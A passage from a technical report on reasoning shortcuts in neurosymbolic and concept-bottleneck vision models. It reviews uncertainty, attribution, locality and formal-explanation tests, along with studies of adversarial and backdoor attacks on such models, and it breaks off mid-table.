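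The paper compares this with the other methods on single digits from 0 to 5. The label has one value for 0, another for 1 or 2, and a third for 3, 4 or 5, so training can identify only the 0. The results are averages over 20 runs, or over four ensembles for BEARS. Entropy is measured in nats. An ideal model would score 0.94 if the digits 1 to 5 were equally frequent (own calculation).

| Method | Label accuracy | Calibration error, digit 0 | Calibration error, digits 1–5 | Entropy, digits 1–5 |
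|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.588 | 0.05 |
| Averaging over symmetries | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.94 |
| Diffusion model | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.93 |
| BEARS, mild diversity | 0.997 | 0.007 | 0.102 | 0.91 |
| BEARS, strong diversity | 0.678 | 0.656 | 0.185 | 1.65 |

The diffusion model needed ten times as much training as the ordinary one to reach these figures. With strong diversity, BEARS lost much of its label accuracy and became unreliable even on the 0. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf built their own versions of the rival methods and did not give BEARS or the diffusion model the symmetries. The table therefore measures the value of having the symmetries as much as the quality of the methods.

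A more basic limitation of averaging over symmetries is that it can't show whether a particular network has learned a shortcut. After averaging, a network that has learned the right digits and one that has swapped 1 and 2 both give the two digits a probability of one half each. This uncertainty comes from the rules, so, like a shortcut count, it describes the task.

Averaging over G can also miss shortcuts that merge concepts, since these relabellings aren't reversible. Both shortcuts in MNIST-Half merge digits. If the relabellings act on single digits, as a shared recogniser implies, G contains only the identity, so averaging changes nothing and the model's wrong predictions would stay just as confident.

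### When uncertainty misleads

An ensemble cannot reveal a shortcut that all its members have learned, because their averaged prediction is as certain as each member's. How often this happens depends on whether training usually produces the same grounding. Suppose each of five independently trained members learns the swap with probability 0.55, as in the experiment with zeros and ones. All five would then agree in only 7% of ensembles. If each member learned the same shortcut with probability 0.95, all five would agree in at least 77% of ensembles (own calculation). The poor results of ordinary deep ensembles on MNIST-Half suggest that their members mostly agreed.

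Calibration error can be misleading too. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained 20 models to predict whether exactly one of two digits is odd, and 11 of them swapped odd and even. They split the 20 into two ordinary ensembles of ten, whose concept calibration errors were 0.589 and 0.005. These errors are consistent with six swapped models in the first ensemble and five in the second. An ensemble with six swapped models has a confidence of about 0.6 and is almost always wrong, so its calibration error is close to 0.6. But its entropy is 97% of the maximum (own calculation), so its uncertainty warns of the shortcut nearly as well as that of an evenly split ensemble.

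High entropy can also come from a model that has learned nothing. In the same experiment, an independent model trained towards an even split gave every digit a probability of one half of being odd. Its entropy was maximal and its calibration error was 0.016, about the same as the 0.013 from averaging over symmetries, but its label accuracy of 0.501 showed that it had learned nothing. High concept entropy therefore points to a shortcut only when the model predicts the labels accurately.

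Ordinary noise in the input raises uncertainty as well. The theory behind BEARS sets this case aside by assuming that the image determines the concepts. Part of the uncertainty can be separated out, since the label follows from the concepts:

concept entropy = label entropy + concept entropy that remains once the label is known

Suppose fog hides whether there is a pedestrian, and the model gives probability one half each to "pedestrian only" and "neither". The concept entropy and the label entropy are both 1 bit, so subtracting the label entropy from the concept entropy leaves 0. For the aware car on a clear image, the label entropy is 0, so the difference is the full 1 bit. A developer could look for images with a large difference, which requires no labels. Fog might also produce a large difference by making a red light hard to tell from a pedestrian's red coat, so restricting the check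 to clear images would help.

To test uncertainty directly as a warning signal, one could measure the probability that a randomly chosen wrong concept prediction is more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Marconato and colleagues don't report this for BEARS. The closest evidence is the labelling experiment with coloured shapes and the difference between the digit 0 and the other digits in the table above. Both suggest that uncertainty can distinguish ambiguous concepts from unambiguous ones.

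Separating wrong predictions from right ones is harder. A model averaged over symmetries is equally unsure about every 1 and every 2, whether or not the underlying network reads them correctly. A few concept labels can distinguish the two cases, and the entropy helps identify which inputs to label. If a network either reads the two digits correctly or consistently swaps them, a single labelled 1 is enough to tell which it does.

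## Can explanations of individual predictions reveal a shortcut?

An explanation of a single prediction can reveal a shortcut if a concept responds to the wrong part of the image. When the swapped car stops for a pedestrian, for example, an explanation can show that its "red light" output depends on the pedestrian's pixels. But if a digit recogniser reads every 3 as a 4, the explanation doesn't reveal the shortcut, because the concept has the wrong name but still responds to the correct part of the image.

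Researchers use three kinds of test. Attribution measures which pixels drive a concept. Locality tests change only the irrelevant parts of an image and check whether the concept changes too. In an intervention, a tester sets a concept by hand and checks whether the label changes as the rules say. Here is what each could expose in a model with a fixed program (own analysis):

| Fault | Attribution | Locality | Intervention |
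|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped car | yes | yes | no |
| Merged car | yes, on images without a red light | yes | no |
| "Pedestrian" responds to the pavement | yes | yes | no |
| Recogniser exchanges 3 and 4 | no | no | no |

Attribution and locality tests require someone to know where the pedestrian is. Anyone who has drawn a box around a pedestrian also has a concept label, and comparing labels with predictions would expose the swap more easily. The tests are most useful for the case in the third row, where the model may predict the concept correctly on every test image while relying on the wrong evidence.

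### Which pixels drive a concept

An attribution method scores each pixel or region by its influence on one output. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the output's gradient over images that change gradually from a neutral one to the input. Grad-CAM uses features from near the end of the network, so its heat map is coarser.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied attribution methods to concept bottleneck models trained on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In their examples, the concept "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg color" did not depend on the leg. They published example images but no score, and suspected that the attribution methods might be unsuitable for these models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found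 no distinct regions for different concepts on CUB, however the models were trained.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the comparison into a number. They draw a box of fixed size around the peak of a concept's heat map and check whether it contains the body part that the concept describes. The concept's score is

images where the box contains the true part / images that contain the concept

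and the model's score is the average over all concepts. In one example, the heat map for a grey forehead peaked on the bird's underside. When they removed the head from the picture, the predicted probability of a grey forehead fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

This score would miss part of the merged car's fault. It uses only images that contain the concept, and the merged car's "red light" does respond to red lights. To catch the error, a tester would also have to score images where the model detects a concept that is absent.

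The training labels may explain much of the trouble on CUB. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained models on pictures of three playing cards, with one concept per card. They measured what share of a concept's positive relevance across the three cards fell on the correct one. For most concepts the share was 70% to 80%, compared with 33% for an even spread.

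In another version of the dataset, every hand of the same type had the same cards. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but most concept predictions no longer depended on the right card. The two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could use any of them to predict all three. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, except that the training data included every concept label. A network trained on concept labels can therefore predict the right concept values from the wrong part of the input.

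*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) traced the same problem to the standard CUB labels, which give all birds of a species the same concepts, whether or not they are visible in the image. These labels agree with the annotations of individual images only about 82% of the time. A model that recognises the species can get every concept label right without seeing the wing or the tail.

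To avoid the uncertainties of attribution, Saralajew's group used a network that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the patch behind each score is known exactly. They counted a concept as correctly located if this patch lay within 15% of the bird's bounding-box diagonal from the right body part.

| Training labels | Head concepts correctly located | Body concepts correctly located |
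|---|---|---|
| one set per species | 80% | 18% |
| one set per image | 59% | 46% |

With species labels, the network mostly used the head to predict the colours and patterns of the body, wings and tail. Labels for each image reduced this bias, but the network still located only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts. Restricting a concept to a small patch shows which part of the image the network used, but the network can still use the wrong part.

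### What happens when irrelevant regions change

Attribution estimates a pixel's influence, whereas a locality test measures it by changing the image. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define three scores. "Locality leakage", which is unrelated to the mutual-information scores for leakage, is the largest change in a concept's output that an attacker can cause without touching the concept's own region:

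locality leakage = the maximum of |g(x′) − g(x)| over all x′ that match x inside the region

Here g is the concept's output, x the original image and x′ the altered one. The score is averaged over the concepts. Raman's group searched for x′ with projected gradient descent, which Richards and colleagues also used for their attacks.

The second score, locality intervention, is the largest difference in output across pairs of real images in which the concept has the same true value. The third, locality masking, blacks out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept. The output for a well-grounded concept should change a lot when its own region is masked and hardly at all when the unrelated region is masked.

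The group tested these scores on simple pictures with a triangle or a square at each location. The shape at one location gave no information about the shapes at the others. Every model in the main comparison reached perfect concept accuracy, but the locality leakage was still at least 0.4, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. With adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, the leakage was still between 0.6 and 0.9.

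The scores can disagree about which model is better:

| Model and images | Locality leakage | Change, own region masked | Change, unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, shapes | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding, shapes | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Concept bottleneck, birds | not measured | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Concept embedding, birds | not measured | 0.035 | 0.034 |

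A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. On shapes, it did better than the ordinary model under attack but much worse under masking. Blacking out the other shape barely changed the ordinary model's concept prediction, but an attacker could change it completely by altering that shape's pixels. High locality leakage therefore doesn't prove that a concept relies on the wrong object in ordinary images, since it may only show that the network is easy to attack.

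For birds, masking the relevant part had barely more effect than masking an unrelated one. Saralajew and colleagues found the same for a concept embedding model when they blurred body parts. Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than a random blur. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone reading the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also deletes each concept's region. According to Saralajew and colleagues, its results show that concept scores in one type of model trained without human concept labels kept 87% to 90% of their value after the deletion.

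Locality tests would detect the car model that swaps pedestrians and red lights, because removing a pedestrian from the image changes its "red light" output. They would also detect an extractor that reads two digit images together and reports the digits in the wrong order. They can't detect a recogniser that swaps 3 and 4, because each of its outputs depends only on the correct image.

### Changing the concepts by hand

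An intervention score could measure how often a model returns the label that the rules prescribe after a tester sets its concepts to new values. A model with a fixed program always scores 100%. If a tester sets "pedestrian" to true, the swapped car stops just as a correct car does, because both run the same program. The test therefore checks the rules but not whether the model grounds its concepts correctly.

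Correcting single concepts to their true values can distinguish the swapped car from the merged car, as described earlier. This works because the person making the corrections supplies concept labels.

Interventions are more informative if the model has learned its own rules, since those rules may use a concept for something other than its name suggests. Margeloiu and colleagues found indirect evidence of this in models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays. They trained each model with only one of ten medical concepts. When they trained the concept and the grading together, the root-mean-square error in the grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, whichever concept they used. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The concept's output must therefore have leaked extra information about the grade.

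Saralajew and colleagues argue that if a bird classifier's score for "curved beak" actually tracks the species, the final layer learns to use the score as evidence of the species. A person who looks at the beak and corrects the score then enters a value that describes the beak, but the final layer still treats it as evidence of the species. This argument is plausible, but the group tested only whether the concepts were grounded, not what happened after corrections.

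A tester can also intervene on the image, for instance by painting out a pedestrian. The label alone doesn't reveal the fault here either, because the correct car and the swapped car both switch from "stop" to "go" when the only hazard disappears. The tester can detect the fault only by checking which concept switched off.

### Finding a fault nobody has named

In these tests, the tester knows which object a concept should depend on. Using explanations to find an unknown fault is harder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85%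 of them into that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

The group compared attribution maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a standard measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. Maps from faulty models scored 0.47 to 0.88, but maps from sound models, which ignored the tag, scored 0.41 to 0.81. On dogs, the ranges were almost the same, at 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty models and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones. A map that highlighted the tag was therefore poor evidence that the model used it.

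When the picture had no tag, the maps of faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.75. Adebayo's group concluded that the maps would not alert a developer to the fault. By the group's own rule of thumb, values below 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so some maps did differ. But a developer with a single model has no sound model to compare it with.

The group also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some of the participants which signals to look for. These are the median answers for the faulty model:

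| Explanation shown | Signals not named | Signals named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (an attribution method) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (importance of chosen concepts) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they knew the possible signals and saw TCAV scores. This result is somewhat encouraging for neurosymbolic models because, when the rules are explicit, a solver can list the possible reasoning shortcuts before training. A tester then knows to check whether "red light" responds to pedestrians. No such list exists for spurious features like the pavement.

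*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown signals after all. It also compares explanations from models with and without the fault, so it is better suited to evaluating explanation methods than to inspecting a single model.

Later tests rely less on a person's judgement of single images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings of three models over a whole dataset. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) measures what share of the most important 10% of pixels lies inside a planted patch, and finds that this share rises as the patch becomes more common in training. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how often a planted shortcut is available and checks whether the importance assigned to real concepts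 falls as the model comes to rely on the shortcut.

The clearest detection figures come from *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text. A planted marker in the image raised the image's average share of the attribution from 39.6% to 74.9%. The probability that a shortcut case looked more unusual than a normal one was 0.987 on digits and 1.000 on medical data. But the test kept only cases where the model had verifiably followed the shortcut. The method flags a prediction by comparing it with reference inputs, so a shortcut that a model uses on every image, like the Pathfinder circuit, might not stand out.

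These studies were concerned with spurious features, not with wrong groundings that the rules allow.

### Explanations with a proof

Formal explanations come with a guarantee, while attribution maps are estimates. An abductive explanation is a set of input features whose values guarantee the model's answer, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal, so dropping any feature would break the guarantee.

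In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) compute such explanations for Scallop models in two steps. Suppose a model reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and decides that the first is not greater than the second. A solver first finds that the leading digits, 0 and 1, are enough to determine the program's decision, so the other four digits don't matter. A neural network verifier then finds, in the image of each leading digit, a set of pixels that forces the network to read the digit as it did.

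The guarantee can cover all possible images or only those within a given distance of the original. On six tasks with digits and a simplified PacMan maze, explanations valid for all images used about 16% of the pixels on average, and those valid only within a given distance used about 9%. Explanations valid for all images took between 50 seconds and 8 minutes on average to compute. The networks were very small, with two hidden layers of ten units for the digits. The purely neural models they were compared with were too large for the verification tool.

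The proof covers the model's behaviour, not the meaning of its concepts. If a network reads a 4 as a 3, the explanation correctly lists pixels that force it to output "3", but a person still has to notice that the picture shows a 4.

The method also requires a separate input for each neural decision, such as one image per digit. Neither the car nor Pathfinder meets this condition, because the car's concepts all come from one dashcam image and Pathfinder's facts all come from one picture. The solver could still explain the program's part of a prediction. For every "yes" from the Pathfinder circuit, it would return the same two dots and the same path, and this repetition across images would be a strong warning of a shortcut.

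### A proposed score for the Pathfinder circuit

Richards and colleagues found the Pathfinder circuit by drawing the predicted facts over the image, without using an attribution method. Every dot and path fact has a position, so the facts can also be scored directly. The scheme below and its values are original to this report. The values were calculated for two idealised models, not measured.

One model is correct. The other always predicts a dot at position A and ten path facts leading to position B. For half the images, it also predicts a dot at B, which makes its answer "yes". We assume that each real dot covers nine pixels and can be anywhere, and that the real lines cover a tenth of the 1,984 possible path facts. A fact counts as predicted if its probability is above 0.5.

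Dot overlap is an F1 score in which a hit is a real dot with exactly one predicted dot inside it. Any other predicted dots are false alarms, since the program could treat two dots inside one real dot as a connected pair. Path overlap is the share of predicted path facts that lie on a real line, including the gaps between its dashes. The program that draws the images could record the positions of the real dots and lines.

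**Variation** is the number of facts predicted for only one of two images, divided by the number predicted for at least one of them, averaged over many random pairs.

A fact is deciding if replacing it alone with its value from another image ever changes the program's answer. The measure is the number of deciding facts. Flipping each fact instead would be misleading, because it creates combinations that the network never outputs. For the circuit, it would give 21 deciding facts, including every link of the path, although only the dot at B ever varies.

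| Score | Needs true positions | Correct model | One-dot circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot overlap | yes | 1 | 0.015 |
| Path facts on a real line | yes | 1 | 0.1 |
| Variation | no | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Deciding facts | no | nearly all 3,008 | 1 |

The last count depends on the number of test images. A correct model would need about 1,500 images with connected dots for 95% of the dot facts to change an answer at least once.

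The overlap scores need a baseline, since even a fixed circuit sometimes coincides with a real dot or line. A tester can get one by scoring the facts predicted for one image against the true positions in another. The correct model's dot overlap would fall from 1 to about 0.02, while the circuit's would stay the same because its position doesn't depend on the image.

The two scores that need no labels can prove that a model is faulty, but not that it is sound. Suppose a network predicts every dot and line in mirror image. Reflection doesn't change which dots are connected, so the network still gets every label right, and its scores for variation and deciding facts look perfect. Only the overlap reveals this shortcut. Richards and colleagues suggest rewarding different symbolic representations during training. If developers did this, variation would also stop being a useful warning, because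 a network could earn the reward with varied but meaningless facts.

None of these scores shows what makes the dot at B appear. A locality test could help by erasing one real dot from an image with connected dots and checking which facts change. In a correct model, the dot fact at that place disappears and the answer becomes "no", whereas in the circuit only the dot fact at B can change, wherever the erased dot was.

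## Do reasoning shortcuts make a model easier to attack?

Reasoning shortcuts don't necessarily make a model easier to attack. Some models with a shortcut give the same label as a correct model on every possible image, including any an attacker could produce. This follows from a short proof (own argument), and a shortcut could still do damage where the proof's assumptions fail.

### Why some shortcuts change nothing

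Take a model whose concept extractor has the right grounding, although an attacker may still be able to fool it. Build a second model by adding a relabelling a after the extractor, so that whenever the first model outputs the concept vector c, the second outputs a(c). Assume that the relabelling never changes the label:

b(a(c)) = b(c) for every concept vector c

Both models then return the same label for every image. A perturbation that changes one model's label also changes the other's, so their label robustness is identical at every perturbation limit.

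The same holds when the extractor outputs probabilities. Let p be the probabilities of the correct model and q those of the relabelled one. The relabelling moves the probability of each vector c to a(c), so

q(c′ | x) = the sum of p(c | x) over all c with a(c) = c′

The probability of a label y in the relabelled model is the sum of q(c′ | x) over all c′ with b(c′) = y. This equals the sum of p(c | x) over all c with b(a(c)) = y. Since b(a(c)) = b(c), this is the sum of p(c | x) over all c with b(c) = y, which is p(y | x). So the two models give every label the same probability for every image. Their gradients with respect to the pixels are therefore equal, and a gradient attack takes the same steps against both.

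Suppose, for example, that the correct car gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, so "stop" has a probability of 0.92. An attack lowers these to 0.3 and 0.1, so "stop" falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37 and the car drives on. In the swapped car, the same attack lowers "pedestrian" to 0.3 and "red light" to 0.1, and "stop" again falls to 0.37.

This kind of shortcut can't lower concept robustness either, and may raise it. If an attack makes the correct car predict a red light instead of a pedestrian, its concepts change. The same attack doesn't change the merged car's concepts, because that car already predicts a red light for both hazards. Stable concepts are therefore not evidence that a model's concepts are well grounded.

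### Where the proof stops

The proof requires the relabelling to preserve the label for every concept vector, but training only enforces this for the vectors in the training data. Suppose the training data never shows a pedestrian and a red light together, and the car's extractor outputs "neither" when both are present. The car still makes no mistakes on the training data. But an attacker who starts with an image of a pedestrian can now make the car drive on either by hiding the pedestrian or by making the network detect a red light as well. Only the first attack works against a car with the correct concepts. An attacker can look for such a combination even if it never appears in ordinary test images.

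The proof also assumes that the shortcut model consists of a correct extractor with a relabelling attached, which training doesn't guarantee. A network that only has to output "some hazard" through a single symbol doesn't need to recognise pedestrians or red lights. It might respond to the brake lights of the car in front, and an attacker could then make it drive on by altering those lights. The Pathfinder models, which passed their answer through a single dot, may be networks of this kind.

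A similar shortcut could arise in digit sums. An extractor that sees both images could report 0 and 9 for every pair that adds up to 9, and 6 and 9 for every pair that adds up to 15. The program would still add two digits, but the network would already have computed the sum. Richards and colleagues attribute the robustness of their neurosymbolic models on digit sums to the fixed arithmetic. If they are right, a model with this shortcut should be about as easy to attack as a purely neural one, but nobody seems to have tested this.

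The third exception is that an attack can miss images that would change a model's label. This affects the attack success rate but not robustness, which depends only on the labels the model gives within the perturbation limit. The gradients are equal in the mathematical proof because the program sums exactly over all the concept vectors, but Scallop keeps only the k most likely logical proofs, so a relabelling can change which concepts receive a gradient.

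If an image contains both a pedestrian and a red light and k is 1, the gradient in the correct car reaches only the hazard with the higher probability. Each attack step lowers that probability until the other hazard's is higher. If hiding each hazard takes six steps, the attack needs about twelve. In the merged car, both hazards feed into one output and a single step can lower both, so six steps may be enough. A ten-step attack would then fool the merged car but not the correct one, although a longer attack would fool both (own example). The attack on Pathfinder used ten steps.

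Richards and colleagues suspected that keeping unlikely proofs might give an attack more to exploit at each step. They found that varying k had almost no effect, but they didn't test this on Pathfinder, where a correct model would have to follow long chains of connections and the choice of proofs might matter more.

### Backdoors and reachable targets

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* still provides the best-controlled evidence, a comparison of DeepProbLog with neural models, although it concerns backdoors. For targeted attacks, it measures the attack success rate on images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and whose true label is not the attacker's chosen label. The rate is the share of these images that the model gives the chosen label once the trigger is added.

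In the addition task, the model sees one handwritten digit and receives a second number as plain data, which the attacker can't change. Attacks on DeepProbLog never had a success rate above 0.101. Three attacks on the neural model succeeded at rates of at least 0.84, while a fourth failed against both models on the arithmetic tasks.

Target reachability explains most of this difference. For a target label t, it is

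R(t) = the maximum, over all concept values z, of the share of inputs with b(z, c) = t

where z is the concept that the trigger forces the network to report, and c is the known part of the input. Suppose the target is a sum of 9 and the trigger makes the network read every digit as a 4. The program returns 9 only when the known number is 5, which happens for about one input in ten. Any other digit does no better, so the reachability is about 0.1.

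This ceiling applies when the trigger always forces the same concept. A trigger that forces different digits on different images could raise the ceiling only to about 0.11, because the image contains no information about the known number (own calculation). The neural model has no such ceiling because it can learn to answer 9 whenever it detects the trigger.

The table shows the results for the three attacks that worked on all four tasks.

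| Task and target | Reachability | Attack success, DeepProbLog | Attack success, neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 9 | 0.105 | 0.098–0.099 | 0.863–0.998 |
| Addition, 13 | 0.105 | 0.082–0.101 | 0.840–0.999 |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0 | 0 | 0.599–0.894 |
| Multiplication, 24 | 0.102 | 0.067–0.100 | 0.803–0.896 |
| Multiplication, 0 | 1 | 0.913–0.999 | 0.927–0.999 |
| Clothing, bag | 0.812 | 0.802–0.816 | 0.989–0.999 |
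| Clothing, T-shirt | 0.605 | 0.578–0.588 | 0.980–0.994 |
| Driving, forward | 1 | 0.585–0.973 | 0.512–0.979 |
| Driving, forward and stop | 0 | 0 | 0.422–0.997 |

In the clothing task, the network identifies an item, and the rules accept it only if it suits the same season as a second, known item and covers a different part of the body. The rules accept a bag with any known item except another bag. The attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time with each of those accepted items, and never when the known item was a bag.

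The multiplication results follow the same pattern. The product can be 24 only if the known number is 3, 4, 6 or 8, and each of these needs a different digit in the image. The success rates for the four numbers were 0.137, 0.331, 0.367 and 0.144, which add up to 0.98. The trigger apparently produced different digits in different runs or images, so a higher success rate with one known number meant a lower rate with another.

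According to the paper, the neural model's success rate for the target 13 was at least 0.84 in every attack. Its table confirms this for addition, but one attack on multiplication averaged only 0.599 (standard deviation 0.489). An attack that succeeded almost completely in three of the five runs and failed in the other two would give these figures (own calculation). Some of DeepProbLog's advantage in that row may therefore come from an unreliable attack.

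Reachability is also less informative when every concept comes from the image, as in the driving task, because it is then 1 for any action the rules permit and 0 for any they forbid. DeepProbLog never predicted moving forward and stopping together, which the rules forbid. For permitted actions, the attacks' success rates against DeepProbLog were close to those against the neural model. These rates varied widely between attacks, although reachability was always 1.

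Untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts as a success, show that the protection comes from the rules and doesn't extend to the network. On multiplication, the target was the true product plus one, which changing a single digit often can't produce. One attack had a success rate of 0.006 against DeepProbLog and 0.833 against the neural model. On addition, reading the digit as one higher gives the true sum plus one, which would explain why DeepProbLog had no consistent advantage there. DeepProbLog's encoder formed a separate cluster of features for images with the trigger when only 1% of the training data carried it, earlier than the neural model's did.

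None of this tests whether shortcuts weaken a model, because none of the three tasks allows a reasoning shortcut. In the addition task, the sum and the known number determine the digit in the image, so if the sum is 13 and the known number is 8, the digit must be 5. The same is true of multiplication, except when the known number is 0. In the clothing task, the label is the concept itself. The models should therefore all have roughly the right grounding.

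The driving task, SDD-OIA, allows shortcuts, and DeepProbLog learned poor concepts on it in rsbench. The backdoor study found no extra weakness on this task compared with the neural model. This fits the idea that shortcuts needn't reduce robustness, but the study didn't measure concept quality and had no well-grounded model for comparison.

### Three student theses

Three 2025 bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology studied backdoors in neurosymbolic models. They are small projects with few training runs, so their numbers are much weaker evidence than those above, but one directly examines whether an attack creates shortcuts.

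Langeveld (2025), in *The Effect of Adverserial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained DeepProbLog on digit tasks with and without a backdoor. The thesis calculated an upper bound on shortcut risk, derived from the theory of Yang and colleagues, rather than measuring the shortcuts in the trained models. It concludes that any backdoor increases the number of shortcuts, but on addition the bound for the tuned models was negligibly lower with a backdoor (5.6074) than without one (5.6085). Tuning the clean model had a far larger effect, raising the bound from 4.641 to 5.6085.

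The calculation is doubtful as well. One term of the bound is −ln(1 − (C − 1)ε), where C is the number of possible concepts and ε is the maximum probability the network may give to a wrong one. Langeveld uses the model's accuracy for ε. With ten digits and an accuracy of 0.77, the term becomes −ln(−5.93), which is undefined, so the published values must come from another calculation.

Guranda (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks*, tested Logic Tensor Networks on sums of two digits. The attacker wanted the model to read any digit with a trigger as a 1, and Guranda counted an attack as successful only if the model did so. The success rate ranged from 12% to 100% when one of the two images had a trigger, but was always 0% when both did. Guranda describes the model as robust in the latter case.

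But in one of these experiments, the model still gave the attacker's sum, 2, in 45% of cases. That is close to the 50% expected if it read half of the triggered digits as 0 and the other half as 2, at random (own calculation). If so, the attacker often got the desired label from the wrong concepts, and a score based on digits did not count these successes. The result comes from a single random seed, but it is still a good reason to measure attacks on labels and on concepts separately.

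*Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats* (Hamar, 2025) used Semantic Loss to train a network to recognise 45 attributes of animals. The attacker tried to make the network predict an impossible animal with hooves, flippers and the ability to fly. Rules extracted automatically from the data hardly reduced the attack's success. A set of about 300 rules that Hamar filtered and partly checked by hand clearly reduced it, but poisoning more of the training data overcame this defence. The network learned the attributes from labels, so the thesis provides evidence about rule quality but little about reasoning shortcuts.

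### Attacks on the concepts themselves

An attacker may want to change a model's explanation without changing its label. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes three such attacks. Erasure removes a concept, introduction adds one, and confounding does both. In the driving example, a confounding attack could make the car report a red light instead of a pedestrian but still stop.

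Like the swap, this attack changes the concepts to another vector with the same label, but it does so for one image instead of all of them. A task that allows many shortcuts therefore gives this attacker more options (own argument). Three concept vectors lead to "stop", so an attacker who wants to falsify the reason for stopping has two alternatives. If every concept vector had its own label, the attacker couldn't change the concepts without changing the label. The shortcut count might therefore be more informative about hidden attacks on concepts than about attacks on labels, although it doesn't measure how hard a hidden attack would be on a particular network.

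*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) found standard concept bottleneck models highly vulnerable to attacks on their concept layer. Adding a stability term to the training objective made them much more robust, with little effect on accuracy. The paper describes itself as the first systematic study of such attacks, but the 2025 survey dates the first attacks on these models' concepts to 2023.

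It is less clear whether a concept layer also makes the label easier to attack. Sinha and colleagues (2023) found the concepts fragile and argued that they give an attacker an additional target. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found that bottleneck models kept more label accuracy than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, argue that the two groups measured different things. Both findings can be true, because a model's concepts may change easily while its label stays the same.

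Zhang and colleagues compared a bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier on the same backbone. They created test images with an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They perturbed the images either by changing these numbers slightly or by switching visual attributes on or off before generating the picture. On bird images, the bottleneck model changed its label more often than the ordinary classifier at every perturbation strength they tried. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference with five switched attributes was statistically significant. On a second dataset, with ten classes of everyday objects and animals, both models almost always kept their label.

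The statistical test compared five random subsets of images from one pool, and these could overlap, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the group retrained the models. The group also tested only images on which the two models initially agreed. A generator produced the perturbations, so the results may not apply to the pixel attacks that Richards and colleagues used.

They found that the number of attributes changed in the picture didn't fully account for changes of label. The size of the change in the bottleneck model's concept outputs was a better guide. A developer who wants to predict robustness may therefore learn more from how much a model's concept outputs change under perturbation than from whether the concepts have the right names.

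If correct grounding protects a model, the benefit might show up in part-based models, because they tie a prediction to particular regions of the image. Zhang and colleagues put one such model, PixPNet, through the same evaluation and conclude that interpretable representations don't improve robustness uniformly, but shift which kinds of change a model is sensitive to. Comparing PixPNet with a bottleneck model can't isolate the effect of grounding, since the two also differ in architecture.

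### Fragile features and spurious ones

A common explanation for adversarial weakness, recounted in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), is that networks rely on non-robust features. These patterns help predict the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can alter them with tiny changes to the pixels. For example, a network may recognise a pedestrian partly by a faint texture that people don't notice, and an attacker can change this texture without visibly changing the pedestrian.

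If this explanation is right, a reasoning shortcut matters for robustness only when it changes which features the network uses. The swapped car in the proof uses the same features as the correct car, but with the names exchanged. A network that passes its answer through one symbol can use any feature that predicts the answer, including very fragile ones. But a correct grounding doesn't guarantee robust features either, because a network can label every pedestrian correctly in ordinary images and still rely on the faint texture.

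It would be tempting to extend the argument to shortcuts in the older sense and assume that a model that relies on spurious features must be easier to attack. The evidence points partly the other way. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features. The result depends on how one limits the attacker:

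| Limit on the attacker | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (L1 norm) | more reliance on spurious features |
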